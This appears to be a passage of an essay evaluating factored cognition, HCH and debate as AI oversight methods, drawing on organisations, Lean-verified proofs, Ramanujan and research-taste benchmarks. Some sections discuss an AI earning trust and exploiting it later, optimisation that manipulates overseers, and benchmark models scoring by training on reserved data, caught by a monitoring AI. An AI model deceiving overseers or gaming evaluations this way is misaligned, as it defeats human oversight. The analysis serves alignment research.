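Wei Dai, another researcher, objected that HCH differs from a company in two important ways: everyone in the tree wants the same thing, and labour is free. Economists' models of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears, and the existence of large hierarchical firms becomes puzzling. Wei Dai shared Wentworth's scepticism of HCH, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited labour would fail to solve the problems of real organisations.

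Wentworth replied that organisations also lack information. To improve their work, people have to find out which contributions led to a good or bad result, which is hard even when nobody tries to take undeserved credit. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house. Early in the pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then dropped the rules and let anyone do as they liked, provided they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The price saved time because each person could see from it how much a risk would harm the others. It wasn't needed to prevent cheating, since the housemates trusted each other to report their risks honestly. Wei Dai accepted the example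 but pointed out that people with different interests would also distort such prices. Hours of negotiation are also less of a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour.

Shah listed four differences between HCH and real bureaucracies:

- People in typical bureaucracies do not share the organisation's goals. The AI system that does the work in amplification would, he hoped, simply be trying to do the task.
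- The same AI system fills every position, so developers have to work out a sophisticated way of cooperating only once. A company has to teach it to every employee.
- The trees can be far larger than any human organisation. If each worker asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, though probably not very accurately.
- Governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. These would presumably not apply to a tree of AI systems.

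Wentworth doubted that the workers would have better motives than real bureaucrats, because the proposals he had seen train AI systems to imitate people. He also saw no reason to expect size to help, since bureaucratic problems seem to get worse as organizations grow. He accepted the point about cooperation, but said that if the case for HCH depends on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

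He was pessimistic about a tree of well-meaning people mainly because he expected persuasive errors to spread. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, the next worker passes it on. In a tree with a million workers at the bottom, 1,000 such messages would start upwards if one worker in 1,000 sent one. At each level, people pass on the messages that seem most important, so the one that reaches the top may be the most persuasive of the thousand without being true. Workers would also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, as people do by reflex, which would make the answers more convincing.

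This mechanism is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had measured how strong it would be. One participant suggested that 90% or even 99% of the tree's work could go to monitoring the tree and improving its workers' reasoning. Wentworth answered that the workers would have to figure out how to do this too, which seemed to him about as hard as the alignment problem. He was more receptive to letting workers run experiments, because the results would give them feedback from reality.

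### Writing a contract and checking one

Most of this evidence is about producing something, as amplification does. Debate needs people to check things, which changes the implications of Wentworth's lawyer example. Suppose a second lawyer reads the contract and tells the business owner, "Clause 14 lets the supplier raise the price without asking you." The owner could not have written Clause 14 but can read it and decide whether it is acceptable. An owner with two competing lawyers may therefore avoid a bad contract without knowing how to draft a good one.

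The reviewing lawyer can only raise objections based on facts they know. If the owner plans to sell the business next year and has told nobody, neither lawyer will object to a clause that makes a sale difficult. Similarly, AI debaters may know far more law than the judge but not know what the judge wants.

The engineer's objection is also a stronger objection to amplification than to debate. A single debater can know about lasers, chips and algorithms at once, and so can suggest changing the algorithm to fix the laser. The judge then has to decide whether the change causes a worse problem elsewhere. The opponent can name any such problem it knows of. If it names none, the judge has to assume that it has looked everywhere, which again raises the question of whether debaters can find the flaws in large arguments.

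Companies check work in pieces through audits and code reviews, but the reviewers usually have similar training to the people whose work they review. A company's success with code review is therefore only modest evidence that someone who can't program could follow a debate about code.

It is also hard to tell from companies how far the work itself can be divided. A participant in the discussion pointed out that startups with more employees tend to sell for more, which suggests that the benefits of adding people outweigh the drawbacks. Wentworth thought instead that success leads companies to hire, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also noted that 100 people can obviously do more in a month than one. But factored cognition requires that none of them do a large piece of the thinking.

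Wentworth agreed that some work divides well, such as work on assembly lines. But he argued that solving alignment this way requires splitting every part of the problem, and that a single part which people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the whole solution. This is a strong objection to relying on factored cognition for a complete solution, but a weaker one to using debate for selected questions, provided that when debate fails, it rejects true answers rather than accepting false ones.

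### Polymath

Mathematicians have tried collaborating in public on problems with no obvious way to divide them. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge asked on his blog whether a large group could solve such a problem by posting comments. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that he chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, under this theorem, a solitaire player filling in a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions can't avoid making a line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but Gowers wanted a more elementary one. He announced a solution within six weeks, and the group, which called itself Polymath, later published it.

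Six professional mathematicians did most of the work, and they could all read each other's comments, so the project did not rely on workers with little context. Gowers thought it went quickly partly because an idea that looks promising to one expert may look obviously hopeless to another, who can save the first weeks of effort. The participants helped each other by criticizing ideas, as an opponent does in debate, but here both the critics and their audience were experts.

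### How a program checks a proof

Wentworth was much more optimistic about dividing up mathematics than about dividing up anything involving the physical world. Computer-checked proofs show how far the division can go. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that mathematicians generally leave it to a program such as Lean.

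Consider a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*, by the definition of "even".
2. Therefore *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*, by substitution.
3. 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), by the distributive law.
4. Therefore *a* + *b* is twice a whole number, so it is even, by the definition again.

The program can check step 3 just by confirming that the step has the form *xy* + *xz* = *x*(*y* + *z*). It needs no information about even numbers, the other steps or the purpose of the proof. The distributive law has its own proof, which uses simpler statements, and every branch ends at an axiom or a definition. The proof is therefore a claim tree whose steps are self-contained, like the tasks Ought wanted for its experiments.

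The program also checks that each conclusion follows from the statements before it. The argument about the melting ice cube, in which true claims led to a wrong conclusion, would fail this check.

Formal proofs can help people work on arguments that are too large to hold in mind. The mathematician Peter Scholze was not sure one of his proofs was correct. Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) quotes him calling it "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts". Johan Commelin led a team that checked the proof in Lean and made only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. This is one of the best examples of people successfully checking an argument in pieces, although they were trained mathematicians who each had much more than 15 minutes.

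AI systems have since formalised much larger proofs. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following an account mathematicians wrote in 1995. The formal version, which has to include all the steps that mathematicians leave for a trained reader to supply, came to 13 million lines.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

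The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several checking programs had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the result depends on 1,484,729 definitions and proved statements, and that an independent checker found no errors in any of them.

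A proof like this fails if any step is wrong, so no argument could be more sensitive to error. A checker that made independent mistakes would have to make fewer than one per 148 million items to have a 99% chance of checking the whole proof without a mistake. Human judges are far less accurate than this, but a program can be accurate enough.

Lean checks the whole tree, while debate saves work by following only one path. Because Lean checks every step, nobody has to know where an error might be, and an AI system can't succeed with an obfuscated argument by hiding one bad step among a million good ones. The kind of persuasive message that Wentworth expected to spread through HCH doesn't help the system either, because persuasion has no effect on whether a step follows the rules. A fairly simple program can therefore supervise an AI system that produces proofs no person has understood.

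The checkers can have faults, as an earlier version of Lean did. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, some written by other people in different programming languages. Two came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Programs with different authors are less likely to share a fault than Ought's participants were to fall for the same misleading quotation.

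On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves exactly the same theorems and, according to Rubinstein, passed all six checkers. So a claim tree can be more than 200 times longer than necessary and still be correct. The extra length would matter a great deal to a human judge, though it matters little to a program that can read both versions.

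Few questions outside mathematics have leaves of this kind. The claim "This experiment could detect the effect" does not match a fixed pattern as step 3 does, and no program can derive it from axioms. The Riemann proof shows that checking an argument in tiny pieces can work very well when formal rules settle every piece, but it provides much less evidence about arguments whose pieces require human judgement.

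### What the agents on Navier–Stokes did

A proof can be easy to divide for checking even if the work of finding it is not. Two months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The company used about 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, and formalising it in Lean took another 17, according to the company's account in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

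These figures do not show how the agents divided the work. Ten thousand agents could each solve a small part of a problem, or they could try different approaches to the whole problem until one succeeds. The second arrangement would be evidence that making many attempts helps, but not evidence about factored cognition. Even if the agents did split the problem, each could have worked for hours with a great deal of context.

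It is also disputed how much of the approach they found by themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, says OpenAI started after information about their work reached the company. OpenAI says it was responding to rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.

### What people still have to judge

A program can verify a proof, but people have to decide whether the theorem it proves is the one they meant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ if *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. Someone carelessly translating it into Lean might require only that *a*, *b* and *c* be natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because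 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

In this case people would discover the mistake, because no proof of the false statement would pass. A formal statement that is true but weaker than people intended is more dangerous, because a correct proof of it can look like a proof of something important. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could have been misled.

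Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Other statements are much harder to check. In a recent AI-generated formalisation, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those. People can check such definitions one at a time, but they have to know what each is supposed to mean.

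The written explanation that comes with a formal proof also needs separate checking. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the translation, but this was no evidence that the original argument was correct.

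Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. For example, the written proof uses four extra derivatives to bound a certain quantity, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They argue that the Lean code confirms the theorem but not the explanation that people would read to understand it, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

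When a proof exists only as a written argument, someone has to find its errors. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the post, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models, according to Torres. This is closer to debate than checking a proof in Lean is, because the models looked for particular flaws that mathematicians could then examine. Many potential debate judges, however, would lack those mathematicians' expertise.

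People can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and placed the Riemann proof furthest from something a person could read. Rubinstein has begun a guide to it with help from several AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the central step of the proof to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. A specialist can take in thirteen statements, but not the 1.5 million items behind the formal proof. However, the guide does not yet fully prove any of the thirteen, so a reader who wants to see why they hold still has to read the Lean code.

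## The argument that expertise and intuition cannot be broken into steps

Experts in many fields reach good conclusions without being able to list the steps that led to them. A formal proof, for example, shows that a theorem is true but not how anyone came to think of it. Several critics of factored cognition doubt that people who pass each other short written tasks could reproduce the experts' ability, however many people take part.

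### Ramanujan and the house numbers

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, most of them without a proof. In one story, his friend Mahalanobis read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He had then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

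In the solution, the street has 288 houses and *x* is 204. The house numbers to the left of *x* add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers to the right. A judge with a calculator can check this without knowing what a continued fraction is.

Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, used Ramanujan to question HCH. People who supervise an AI system want to know everything the system knows, so that it can't use knowledge they lack. In Christiano's terms, HCH "epistemically dominates" a computation if it knows everything the computation knows, and HCH is "universal" if it can do this for any computation. Zhu's argument is roughly:

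1. If HCH is universal, it knows everything that an AI theorem-prover with Ramanujan's style of reasoning would know.
2. To know all this, HCH has to reproduce the intuitions behind the theorem-prover's results.
3. HCH works only with explicit, written breakdowns of reasoning.
4. There is no evident reason why such breakdowns should reproduce these intuitions. As far as Zhu knew, no mathematician since Ramanujan has reasoned as he did.
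5. So there is reason to doubt that HCH is universal.

Zhu was unsure about the second premise and accepted that explicit breakdowns are good enough for verifying Ramanujan's results. This concession limits the argument to HCH, which has to find the answer. In a debate, one debater can state that *n* is 288 and *x* is 204, and the judge can add up the numbers.

A commenter on Zhu's post thought that the stories exaggerate how mysterious Ramanujan's insights were. The condition in the puzzle is the same as *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which a mathematician can rearrange into

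(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians know how to solve with continued fractions. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see all this within a minute. The commenter also quotes an account of Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan wrote before moving to Cambridge. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Even Ramanujan's famous remark that 1,729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways came from a notebook entry he had made years before, not from a flash of insight.

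If Berndt is right, Ramanujan had reasons for his results, and long practice let him go through them very quickly. That makes him a weaker example of intuition that cannot be broken into steps, but the objection to HCH still stands, because a worker with 15 minutes has no time for that practice.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the general form of the problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Applied to factored cognition, the argument is:

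1. An expert's judgement depends partly on tacit knowledge.
2. Workers in a tree, and judges in a debate, receive only what someone has put into words.
3. So they don't receive part of what makes the expert's judgement good.

The conclusion follows, but it's less damaging than it looks, because "can't put into words" has several meanings. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve has to be sharper at low speeds than at high ones. Most cyclists follow this rule without knowing it. A physicist who can't ride a bicycle could still state the rule and prove that it works. Someone who says that an expert can't explain a judgement may therefore mean any of these:

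- The expert can't state the reasons, although reasons exist and someone else might find them.
- No reasons exist that are short enough for a judge to use.
- Reasons exist, but the judge lacks the concepts needed to understand them.

If an expert has reasons but can't state them, HCH may fail, but debate won't necessarily fail too. Workers in HCH who are copies of the expert can all use the expert's intuition, but if the problem needs an intuition that nobody in the tree has, written messages can't supply it. A debater needs only an argument that the judge can check, even one unrelated to how the debater found the answer.

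Debate also fails if no usable reasons exist, meaning that the debaters can't work out the argument themselves or that its paths never reach anything the judge can check. An enormous argument tree can still be usable, because the judge follows only one path through it. A commenter on Harth's series gave an example of how simple knowledge can become very long when written down. Programmers often rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule is false, but it's useful to programmers who notice the exceptions when they come up, such as file paths or calls to the operating system. To state everything they know, they would have to list every exception in advance.

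The commenter compared a worker in a factored system to someone who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves, and so can't speak up when an exception matters. In a debate, the opponent can still speak up. If a debater applies the rule to a program that uses file paths, the opponent can point out the exception, and nobody has to list the others. Debate can therefore use some tacit knowledge that would be too long to write out in full, provided that each piece is easy to state when it becomes relevant.

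Missing concepts are a more serious problem for HCH than for debate. In HCH, the tree has to manage without a concept unless some worker in it has that concept. In a debate, the debaters already have the concept and can define it for the judge or argue in terms the judge knows. That works for a concept with a short definition, but it may not work for one that people learn from hundreds of cases, such as what makes a symptom worrying to an experienced doctor. If it doesn't, debate fails with that judge, though it might still work with a judge who has the training.

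### A day to learn algebra

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most detailed argument about missing concepts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines agents who each work for one day and then stop. They begin with arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

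Training changes a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The simplest methods look only at how steeply the error rises or falls with each parameter. Hessian-free optimisation also uses information about how those slopes change, but avoids writing out the full table of changes, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. A beginner can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he saw no similar picture that would explain this method well enough for an engineer to use it. His argument is:

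1. No agent has time to understand more than algebra.
2. Nobody can invent Hessian-free optimisation without understanding calculus.
3. So if the system invents it, the agents must be carrying out a procedure that none of them understands.
4. An agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands.
5. So either the system can't make the invention, or the agents' good intentions don't ensure that the system uses it well.

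The last two steps borrow from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used the example to argue that following rules isn't understanding. Yudkowsky argued instead that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. He called Christiano's tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

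In replies included in the same post, Christiano agreed that combining well-meaning parts doesn't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He planned to start with agents that don't pursue harmful goals and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. He also thought such a system could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He described this as a disagreement about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks about which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions. The SAT questions that Ought used later that year didn't test Yudkowsky's claim, because the participants already had all the concepts they needed.

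Yudkowsky also questioned whether more thinking always leads to better answers. He imagined a neural network that plays Go somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A second network that learns to imitate the longer runs can't get past that point, because it gets no outside feedback on which moves are good. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano had used as a model for amplification, doesn't have this problem, since the rules of Go determine who won. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. But he expected people's answers to become good enough eventually, even if each person has only a short time.

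Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against debate, where the debaters can understand the method even if the judge doesn't. Suppose they disagree about how fast the slope of *x*³ is changing at *x* = 2. One debater gives the slope as 12 at 2 and about 12.12 at 2.01. The judge subtracts, divides by 0.01 and gets about 12, which is the second derivative. Once the judge has accepted the two slopes and the definition of the second derivative, this takes only arithmetic. But the judge can't learn from the arithmetic whether the method will help to train a particular network, or why anyone wants to train it.

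On AXRP, Barnes described how a debate might address a plan's purpose. One copy of a model proposes a plan, and the other replies that its real purpose is to give the model a lot of power. If the critic can back this up, the judge rejects the plan. The judge has to understand the consequence but not all the mathematics behind it. The critic still has to connect the mathematics to the consequence in steps the judge can check, so judges who know very little about the subject may not be able to tell a justified warning from an invented one.

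### Good questions come late

Yudkowsky's agents lack concepts. Harth objects to HCH because people also need time to discover which questions to ask. Harth compared a person who thinks about a hard problem alone for a hundred years with one who spends an hour on it at the top of an HCH tree and gets an excellent answer to every sub-question that isn't too hard for the workers below.

Both of them split the problem into parts, so the difference must be in how they do it. The person with an hour can ask only a limited number of questions, which would be enough if every good answer brought them, say, a tenth of the way to the solution. For an easy problem, one answer can bring them much further. To write 1/(*a* + *bi*) without a complex number in the denominator, a student needs only the hint to multiply the top and bottom by *a* − *bi*. But for a problem like Goldbach's conjecture, that every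 even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the answer to any one obvious question hardly helps.

Harth thought it more realistic that the value of an answer depends on how much the person already understands. If each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction *c*, then *t* answers multiply it by

(1 + *c*)^*t*.

Suppose each answer from the tree increases the person's understanding by 10%, and they ask 60 questions in the hour. Their understanding grows about 300-fold. The person who thinks alone has to answer their own questions and gains only 0.01% from each. They catch up after about 57,000 questions and continue to improve. The numbers are only illustrative, and Harth noted that real progress comes in jumps, but the model shows why a very long series of mediocre answers could be more useful than a short series of excellent ones.

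The argument then has these steps:

1. People find good sub-questions by using what they learned from earlier ones.
2. On a hard problem, this requires switching between asking and answering many times.
3. A worker in HCH has time for only a few switches.
4. So above some level of difficulty, the worker can't find a good decomposition, even if all the answers from below are perfect.

A chess player, for instance, may study several lines of play before realising that most of them fail because the opponent's bishop can trap the queen. The player can then ask how to deal with the bishop. A worker could have answered this question at the start, but nobody knew to ask it.

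Harth doubted that the worker could solve this by asking the tree which question to ask next, because finding the perfect questions is about as hard as solving the problem. After the first few questions, the worker would also have to write down everything they had learned so far for someone else to use, and some of it would get lost. Harth believed that one of the main ideas in the series on factored cognition had started as a footnote. A worker who reported only the answer to the assigned question might have left that footnote out.

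Harth also considered a version of HCH in which workers can return to the same copy several times and refer other workers to it. This should help with the lost context, but Harth didn't think it would solve the rest of the problem. Harth gave an 85% probability that Ought would fail at something like getting people who didn't know the material, and had at most 30 minutes each, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook. Before writing the series, Harth would have said between 50% and 60%. Ought had already stopped its experiments, so nobody tested the prediction.

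Debate avoids most of this, because the debaters can start with the best question. But the judge still can't learn a new skill during the debate if learning it takes many examples. Harth thought this might not matter, since understanding arguments seems to require only a limited set of skills, as formal logic suggests. The Riemann proof supports that view for mathematics, where a small program can check any argument. There is no comparable set of rules for deciding whether an experiment was well designed, and a judge who has never run one may not see why a small flaw in it is serious.

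### Finding a different justification

The simplest reply is that debaters can justify an intuition afterwards by other means. Barnes thought AI systems might be better at this than people. People may forget how they reached a conclusion because remembering was never very useful to them, whereas debate training rewards a system for explaining its conclusions convincingly.

But someone has to find the other justification, and this can take a long time. Mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, but in 2011 and 2012, almost a century after his death, they were still finding that passing comments in his writings were deep results. An honest debater with an intuition this good but no proof has little evidence to show the judge. It can either admit that it can't settle the question or lose to an opponent with a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

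A new justification also doesn't show why the AI system gave the answer. Suppose a system recommends a supplier because similar recommendations earned high rewards in training, and then finds that the supplier has low prices and a good safety record. The judge can check the prices and the record, and the recommendation may well be sound. But if the system has some other reason to prefer this supplier, the justification won't include it, and the judge has to rely on the opponent to know about it and bring it up.

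### Searching with 2¹⁰⁰ people

Shah replied to Harth that a tree could make up for a lack of insight by searching. He didn't expect the reasoning in a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰, to look anything like one person's. He thought that even with a billion people, methods closer to brute force become much more feasible.

The puzzle about the street shows how well this can work. There are 451 possible values of *n* from 50 to 500. If 451 workers each take one value and check whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a square, only the worker with 288 finds one. The tree produces the right answer without anyone thinking of continued fractions. However, it doesn't produce Ramanujan's general solution, so a longer street would require another search.

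For harder problems, even 2¹⁰⁰ people can't try everything. There are about that many strings of 21 letters, so if each person tried one string, the tree could cover only the arguments that fit into 21 letters. To find a longer argument, the workers have to discard most possibilities without examining them. This takes a sense of which ideas are promising, which the critics say the tree lacks.

A search also needs a reliable test for success. In the puzzle, a number is either a square or it isn't. Suppose instead that the workers judge arguments about economic policy and wrongly accept one bad argument in a billion. If they look at 10³⁰ bad arguments, they will accept about 10²¹. A good argument would be very hard to find among so many, and the most convincing one might well be wrong.

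Yudkowsky had a related worry that the workers might end up running a procedure that generates proposals, keeps those they approve of most, and varies them to get even more approval. If this procedure became much cleverer than the workers, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that amplification works only if it can increase ability without this kind of optimisation. Harth had excluded brute force for a different reason, that decompositions are supposed to make a problem simpler.

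Shah's reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. He didn't expect small groups of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks. If he is right, the failure of a group of 40 is weak evidence that a tree of 10³⁰ would fail. But no experiment with people could show that the tree would succeed.

### Trusting an intuition because it works

Christiano's idea of universality gives another answer to Zhu, which is that HCH may not have to reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions. A universal reasoner can use an intuition simply because it works. People in the tree can check how often the theorem-prover has been right. If they check 1,000 of its claims, chosen at random, and all are true, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such claims are false. They then have a reason to trust the next such claim before anyone has proved it.

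This reasoning applies only to claims like the ones they checked. The record of 1,000 successes fits the hypothesis that the theorem-prover's claims are true, but fits equally well the hypothesis that its claims are true whenever someone can check them. The second hypothesis is absurd for Ramanujan, but it's a real possibility for an AI system that tells the truth to earn people's trust and plans to exploit it later. To rule this out, HCH has to know what is going on inside the system, and the system's past answers don't show that.

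Finding out could require a very large budget. Christiano had assumed that if HCH can simulate a computation with a budget of *N*, it should be able to learn all the knowledge in the computation with a budget of *kN*, where *k* is a fixed number. Another commenter on Zhu's post doubted this. To understand an AI theorem-prover, the workers might have to disentangle a very convoluted program and develop new theory to explain why it works. The commenter thought the budget needed could grow faster than any fixed power of *N*. A more cautious version of HCH would reject every computation that it can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but HCH would lose the most useful intuitions, because those are likely to be the hardest to understand.

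A judge can check a source's track record instead of the steps of its argument. The track record shows how often the source has been right, but not why this particular answer is right. Nobody needs to break the judgement into parts, so none of the critics' arguments apply. This method requires many similar questions whose answers people can find out soon enough to be useful.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a recent benchmark, measures AI systems' judgement in choosing experiments. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test proposes experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

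They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A system scores 2 if it matches the baseline's result with half the computing time. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The score depends only on how well the system's solutions do on data it never saw and how much computing time it needed to reach them, so nobody had to define a good choice of experiment. This matters because the system's choices didn't always look good. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. A judge who assessed its work step by step would probably have marked it down for this, but it scored about 1.7 overall, although that score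 is too uncertain to show that it beat the experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models' intuitions about single experiments by asking them to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. People can compare such a prediction with the result, so the model doesn't have to explain it.

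All this depends on having results to compare with. The researchers chose tasks that are easy to verify, and scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. On four tasks, they also withheld the scoring method from the AI systems. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, since the experts knew how their work would be scored.

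The researchers also had to look at the work itself, even though they scored it by results. A system can get a high score by breaking the rules, so another AI system read the records of every attempt, and people confirmed the violations it found. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. None of the final submissions from the newest models broke the rules, but the researchers could know this only by checking how the models got their scores.

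TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on, which is much harder to score by results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. It had no results to score against, so the standard was the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with these on 60% of the 92 pairs, while human researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but not the concrete approaches. Published work is closer to an outcome than preferences are, but it shows what researchers chose to work on, not whether they chose well.

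A research direction may take years to succeed or fail, and developers hoped that debate and amplification would let them train AI systems without waiting for that feedback. Track records are therefore most useful for questions with quick feedback, where developers need debate least.

### Writing down what the data taught

A judge in a debate can't use a track record that neither debater can produce. On AXRP, Barnes gave an example from physics. One debater says that a problem is easier to get right by considering energy than forces. It has no logical argument for this, but considering energy worked better on the many problems it saw in training. The other debater says that forces worked better in its experience.

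In principle, the debaters can settle this like the dispute about the company's accounts, by narrowing it down to a single problem in the training data. But neither debater has a record of how well each approach did on each part of the data, because a neural network keeps the heuristic it learned and not the cases behind it. The debaters therefore can't use the reasons that exist for preferring one approach.

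Barnes and Christiano's proposal for knowledge of this kind is called imitative generalisation. The idea is to go through the data once and put what it teaches into a form that people can use. Barnes explained it with pictures of dogs. Suppose people who know nothing about breeds have a set of labelled photos and want to label some new ones. In the labelled photos, every husky happens to be standing in snow. An ordinary neural network may learn that snow means "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation would work like this:

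1. An AI system proposes a book of instructions for telling breeds apart.
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are, before considering the photos.
3. People follow the instructions to label the photos, and the developers compare their labels with the correct ones.
4. The system looks for the book that does best on both counts together.
5. People use this book to label some of the new photos, and a second AI system learns to imitate them.

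In symbols, if *z* is the book, *x*ᵢ a photo and *y*ᵢ its correct label, the system looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*),

where people supply both probabilities. P(*z*) is how plausible they find the book, and P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*) is how likely they think the correct label is if the book is right. Suppose that one book describes a husky as a fluffy grey dog with pointed ears, while another says to look for snow. If both fit the labelled photos equally well, the sum is the same for both and the first term decides. People know enough about animals to find the description of the dog far more plausible, so that book wins.

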